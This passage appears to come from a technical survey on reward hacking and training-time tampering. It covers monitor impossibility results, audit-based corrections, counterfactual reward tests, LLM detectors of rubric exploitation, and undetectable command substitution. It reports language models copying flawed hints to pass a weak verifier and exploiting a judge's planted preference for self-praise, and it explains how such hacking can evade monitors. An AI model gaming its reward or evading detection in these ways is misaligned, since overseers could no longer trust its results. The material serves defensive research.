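Rerunning the same verifier doesn't help, because B passes in all three worlds. Trying it on new answers doesn't help either, because their results are also the same in every world. For example, a function that always returns 4 passes and one that always returns 5 fails. Recomputing the reward is such a rerun, so its residual is zero whatever the designers wanted. A second test, such as $f(3)$, would distinguish A, which returns 6, from B, which returns 9. But somebody has to supply the correct value, which is new information about the designers' intention.

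Proposition 4.2 assumes the monitor knows that some of the accepted answers are wrong. This rules out world 1, but worlds 2 and 3 still produce identical records, so any label the monitor gives B is right in one and wrong in the other. Its error probabilities in these two worlds therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

A defender might settle for reducing hacks without identifying them. Moya and colleagues define selective control as lowering the probability of hacks without lowering the probability of correct answers. In world 2, this requires making B less likely but not A, while world 3 requires the reverse. A controller that uses only the training record makes the same update in both worlds, so it can't achieve selective control in both (Proposition 4.3).

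The result applies to a common safeguard, the KL penalty, which penalizes large changes from an earlier version of the model. If the KL divergence between the two versions is $k$, the probability of a hack can differ between them by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. This limit applies equally to the growth of new hacks and the removal of old ones.

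All three propositions rule out only a guarantee that holds for every possible intention, so a monitor may still work on some tasks. If the prompt had asked for a function that doubles a number, anyone who understood the prompt could have dismissed worlds 1 and 3. How much a practical method can detect depends on the information it has about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts.

### Audits that reveal correct answers

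The paper's remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. Each audit rules out every intention inconsistent with its result. For example, one audit of answer B would distinguish world 2 from world 3.

Training then has to use this information without suppressing correct answers by accident. Let $g$ be the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction of ordinary training, and let $h$ be the gradient of the hack probability. Moving against $h$ reduces hacks but may also reduce acceptance. The paper therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ and adds the correction

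$$u = -\lambda h_\perp, \qquad h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Because $u$ is at right angles to $g$, it doesn't change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Any probability that the correction takes from hacks must therefore go to correct answers. The hack probability falls when

$$\lambda \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2 > g \cdot h,$$

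that is, when the correction outweighs the push towards hacks from the reward.

The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the model can produce. If the defender can audit only some of the accepted answers, it can audit each with a known probability and weight each hack it finds by the inverse of that probability. For example, if the probability is one quarter, each hack counts four times. The estimate of $h$ is then right on average, but it is noisy when audits are rare, and it misses hacks in any kind of answer that the audits always skip.

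Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule in the prompt. An answer was correct only if all twelve resulting digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits included errors, so copying it earned the full reward. After an initial stage of imitating example answers, the model had 20 rounds of GRPO training. The table gives averages over five runs, on new prompts:

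| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

In the second row, the model would appear almost perfect while getting nearly every answer wrong. A defender who recomputed the rewards would find no mismatch, because comparing the same two digits always gives the same result.

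Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing, and lowered correctness by only two percentage points. The projection that makes $u$ perpendicular to $g$ mattered less than the theory might suggest. Correctness rose faster with it, reaching 85.0% after five rounds compared with 65.6% without it. But with full auditing, final correctness was slightly higher without the projection (98.4%) than with it (97.2%).

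The audits in this experiment were unrealistically easy because a program could compute all twelve digits. Designers who could do that would use the full check as the reward. Audits are more useful when checking every answer would take too much work. For the delivery robot, an audit could be a person at the dock who looks for the parcel. If a tenth of the dockings happened without a parcel, checking 30 randomly chosen dockings would find at least one such case with a probability of about 96%.

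### Testing the reward rule with edited records

A defender who can state part of the intended behavior as a rule can test the reward function before training begins. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents, which are language models that search a collection of passages and cite some of them in their answers. The rule is that an agent may cite only passages it has retrieved, and the test checks whether the reward function ever scores a record that breaks this rule higher than one that follows it.

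Each counterfactual test of the rule changes one part of the record of a real run and scores both versions. One edit deletes the searches but keeps the answer and its citations. Another replaces a citation with an invented one, and the third replaces it with a real passage that the agent never retrieved. An edit succeeds if the altered record scores at least as high as the original. The edited records never enter the training data.

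The original reward combined answer quality and support from the cited passages with penalties for faults such as invalid actions. It already included a small penalty for citing unretrieved passages, worth about 0.08. Liu and colleagues compared it with a version that added a further penalty of 1.2 for this fault, and with one that added many penalties at once. They tested 593 questions and, for unretrieved citations, up to eight replacement passages per record:

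| Reward | Searches deleted | Invented citation | Unretrieved citation, first replacement | Unretrieved citation, best replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 4.30% | 6.66% |
| With one stronger penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With many penalties | 0% | 0% | 1.69% | 3.37% |

Adding many penalties made the reward easier to exploit than adding one. In one case, the edit raised the original reward by about 0.81. With the single penalty, the same edit lowered the reward by 0.39. The version with many penalties also deducted 0.8 from the unedited record, because its citation wasn't on the benchmark's list of supporting passages. The edit removed that deduction, so the edited record scored 0.41 higher than the unedited one.

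Zero successes in 593 questions doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the rate is $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{593}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

$$(1-p)^{593} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/593} \approx 0.50\%.$$

A rate above 0.5% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.1% would have produced none about 55% of the time, so the test can't distinguish it from zero. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 questions without a success.

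The bound covers similar questions and the same way of choosing edits, but not an agent that finds a different way to break the rule. Liu and colleagues give a simpler explanation of the zero for the edits they tried. The largest gain under the original reward was about 0.81, so a penalty of 1.2 would always outweigh it.

The repaired reward had an uncertain effect on training. Only 18 of 58,368 training trajectories triggered the stronger penalty. Because GRPO subtracts each group's mean reward, the penalty has no effect if every answer in a group receives it. This happened in two of the seven groups that contained a penalty. On new questions, the agent trained with the repaired reward had citation precision about two percentage points higher than the agent trained with the original reward. But it cited unretrieved passages in 6 of 3,072 sampled answers, while the other agent never did.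 Each reward had only one training run, so the better citations may come from ordinary variation between runs.

A perfect score on this test wouldn't show that an agent did everything intended, because it could still retrieve and cite a passage that doesn't support its answer.

### Looking for reward hacking in the training log

Sometimes the designers can't state the rule that the agent is breaking. This is common when another language model judges the answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, because the judge may have preferences that nobody intended. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could notice an agent exploiting such a preference without access to a clean reward.

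The researchers planted the preferences so that they would know the right answer in advance. One judge gave an ordinary score, which they treated as the clean reward. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 when it detected a particular feature, such as self-praise, certain words or polite closing phrases. They trained the agent, Qwen3-4B, on the sum. It learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, and its total reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell.

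Wang and colleagues dated the start of the hacking by two signs: a widening gap between the total and clean rewards, and the spread of the planted feature among high-scoring answers. The six dates ranged from step 68 to step 478. The main detectors saw the prompts, answers, rubrics, step numbers and total scores, but neither the clean reward nor the bonus. They had to find the step at which hacking began:

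| Detector | Runs missed | Total error in the starting step |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Specialized agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 6 | 167 steps |
| Claude Code with four different models | 0 of 6 | 198–420 steps |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 3 of 6 | 217 steps over three runs |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 steps over three runs |

The specialized agent compares answers from early and late in training, finds a feature that has become more common, and searches the steps in between for the point where it began to spread. The best version missed that point by an average of 20 steps, and 82 of its 120 total steps of error came from one run in which the change was gradual. It cost about five cents per run. The fixed monitors also read the agent's reasoning, but they judged each of 16 sampled steps separately, which makes slow changes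 in style easy to miss because a single polite closing looks harmless.

The detectors were sometimes better at identifying when a fault began than what caused it. In a run where the planted preference was for polite closings, the best agent located the start to within seven steps but described the fault as padding with commentary. Someone who relied on that description might repair the wrong part of the judge.

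The results also don't measure false alarms, because every run in the comparison contained hacking. The detector caught all six, but so would one that always reported hacking. The experiments included two settings in which the agent never exploited the bonus, but Wang and colleagues report no detector results for those. Until someone tests the detector on enough honest runs, we won't know whether its alarms are reliable.

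The detections don't contradict Proposition 4.1, because the agent relied on knowledge of what makes an answer good, for example that praising your own medical advice doesn't improve it. If the designers had wanted self-praise, the log would have looked the same and the alarm would have been false.

### Correct rewards in a false simulator

An agent can learn the wrong behavior even when its reward function expresses what its designers intended. Research published in February 2026 found that an untrusted simulator can implant unwanted behavior in an agent without altering the rewards or even observing them. The adversary controls the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows each action.

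The value of an action depends on both its reward and what happens next, so changing the transition probabilities can change which action is best even if the reward function stays the same.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the dock along the corridor in five steps or through a laboratory in six. It trains in a simulator whose supplier has made the wheels slip on half of all moves in the corridor:

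| Route | Steps in the building | Total reward | Average steps in the simulator | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Laboratory | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The robot learns to go through the laboratory, although the corridor is better in the real building. Every reward in the log is correct, because a simulated slip earns −1 and reaching the simulated dock earns +10. The record is also accurate, since the simulated robot did slip. All five premises hold, and every residual is zero.

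This crude change would be easy to notice by watching the trained robot. But ordinary testing could miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, because the testers might never create those circumstances.

A defender with a trusted copy of the simulator can check the dynamics in the same way as the reward, by loading the recorded state, action and random seed, recomputing the next state, and comparing the two. Without a trusted copy, the defender has to compare the simulator with the real robot, which is harder because outcomes vary by chance. If real wheels slip on 10% of moves and simulated ones on 12%, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 1,850 simulated moves to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulators also differ from real robots when nobody has tampered with them, so a difference doesn't by itself prove an attack.

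### Commands that the motors don't follow

An adversary can also change the agent's commands before they reach the motors, so that the robot carries out a different action from the one the agent chose. If the reward depends only on the robot's position, the defender's record can contain everything needed to recompute the reward without showing that the action was replaced.

For one state $s$, let each row of a matrix $P_s$ give the probabilities of the next states after one action. Let $M_s$ be a second matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the probability that the adversary carries out action $b$ when the agent commands $a$. The transitions that the defender observes after each command then have the probabilities $M_s P_s$. The substitution leaves them unchanged if

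$$M_s P_s = P_s.$$

If nothing is substituted, $M_s$ is the identity matrix and the condition holds. It can hold for any other $M_s$ only if at least one row of $P_s$ is a weighted average of the other rows.

For example, suppose the delivery robot can move forward from square 2 with low, medium or high motor power. The columns below give the probabilities of slipping and staying on square 2, and of reaching square 3:

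$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The adversary leaves low and high commands alone but replaces each medium command with low or high power, chosen by a coin toss. The middle row of $MP$ is

$$0.5 \times (0.2,\ 0.8) + 0.5 \times (0,\ 1) = (0.1,\ 0.9),$$

which is the same as the middle row of $P$. The robot still slips on 10% of medium commands. If the same condition holds in every state and the adversary makes each substitution independently, the entire log of positions, commands and rewards has the same distribution as an honest log. No test of that log can then have a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. Meanwhile, the bursts of high power may be jolting the parcel and wearing out the motor.

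If the robot had only the low and high settings, neither row would be a weighted average of the other, and every substitution would change the observed probabilities. For example, replacing high power with low would cause slips after a high-power command, which should never produce them.

Recording the commands matters too. Suppose a robot has two settings, "high" and "low", and uses each half of the time, regardless of what happened before. If an adversary swapped them, the distribution of the robot's positions would not change, but a defender who also recorded the commands would see slips after "high" instead of "low".

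The defender can expose the first substitution by measuring the current at the motor. This adds outcomes to the matrix, and the medium row is no longer an average of the others, because medium power draws a medium current and the adversary's mixture never does. The meter, like any other trusted sensor, has to be outside the adversary's control. If the reward also penalized power use, the defender would need this measurement even to recompute the reward, because the recorded command would no longer match the power actually used.

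### When the agent sees something false

The fooled position sensor gave the reward a false input, but an adversary can also give false observations only to the agent. Suppose a robot steers by its own camera, while trusted sensors in the floor determine its reward. An adversary who alters the camera images during training can teach the robot to associate an image with the wrong action, even though the floor sensors report every move correctly.

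In a simulator, the defender can render the camera image again from the trusted state and compare it with the one the agent received. On a physical robot, a second camera can give an approximate comparison, but lighting and viewing angle will make the images differ even without tampering. Software may also change the image after it leaves the camera, so the defender has to compare the version that training actually used, as with the logged reward.

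A wider check therefore has to cover several parts of each step:

| Part of the step | Possible fault when the reward is correct | What the defender can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The simulator produces the wrong next state | The logged next state and one from a trusted simulator or real trials |
| Executed action | The motors carry out a different command | The agent's command and a separate measurement at the motor |
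| Observation | The agent receives a false view of the state | The agent's input and one made from trusted state |
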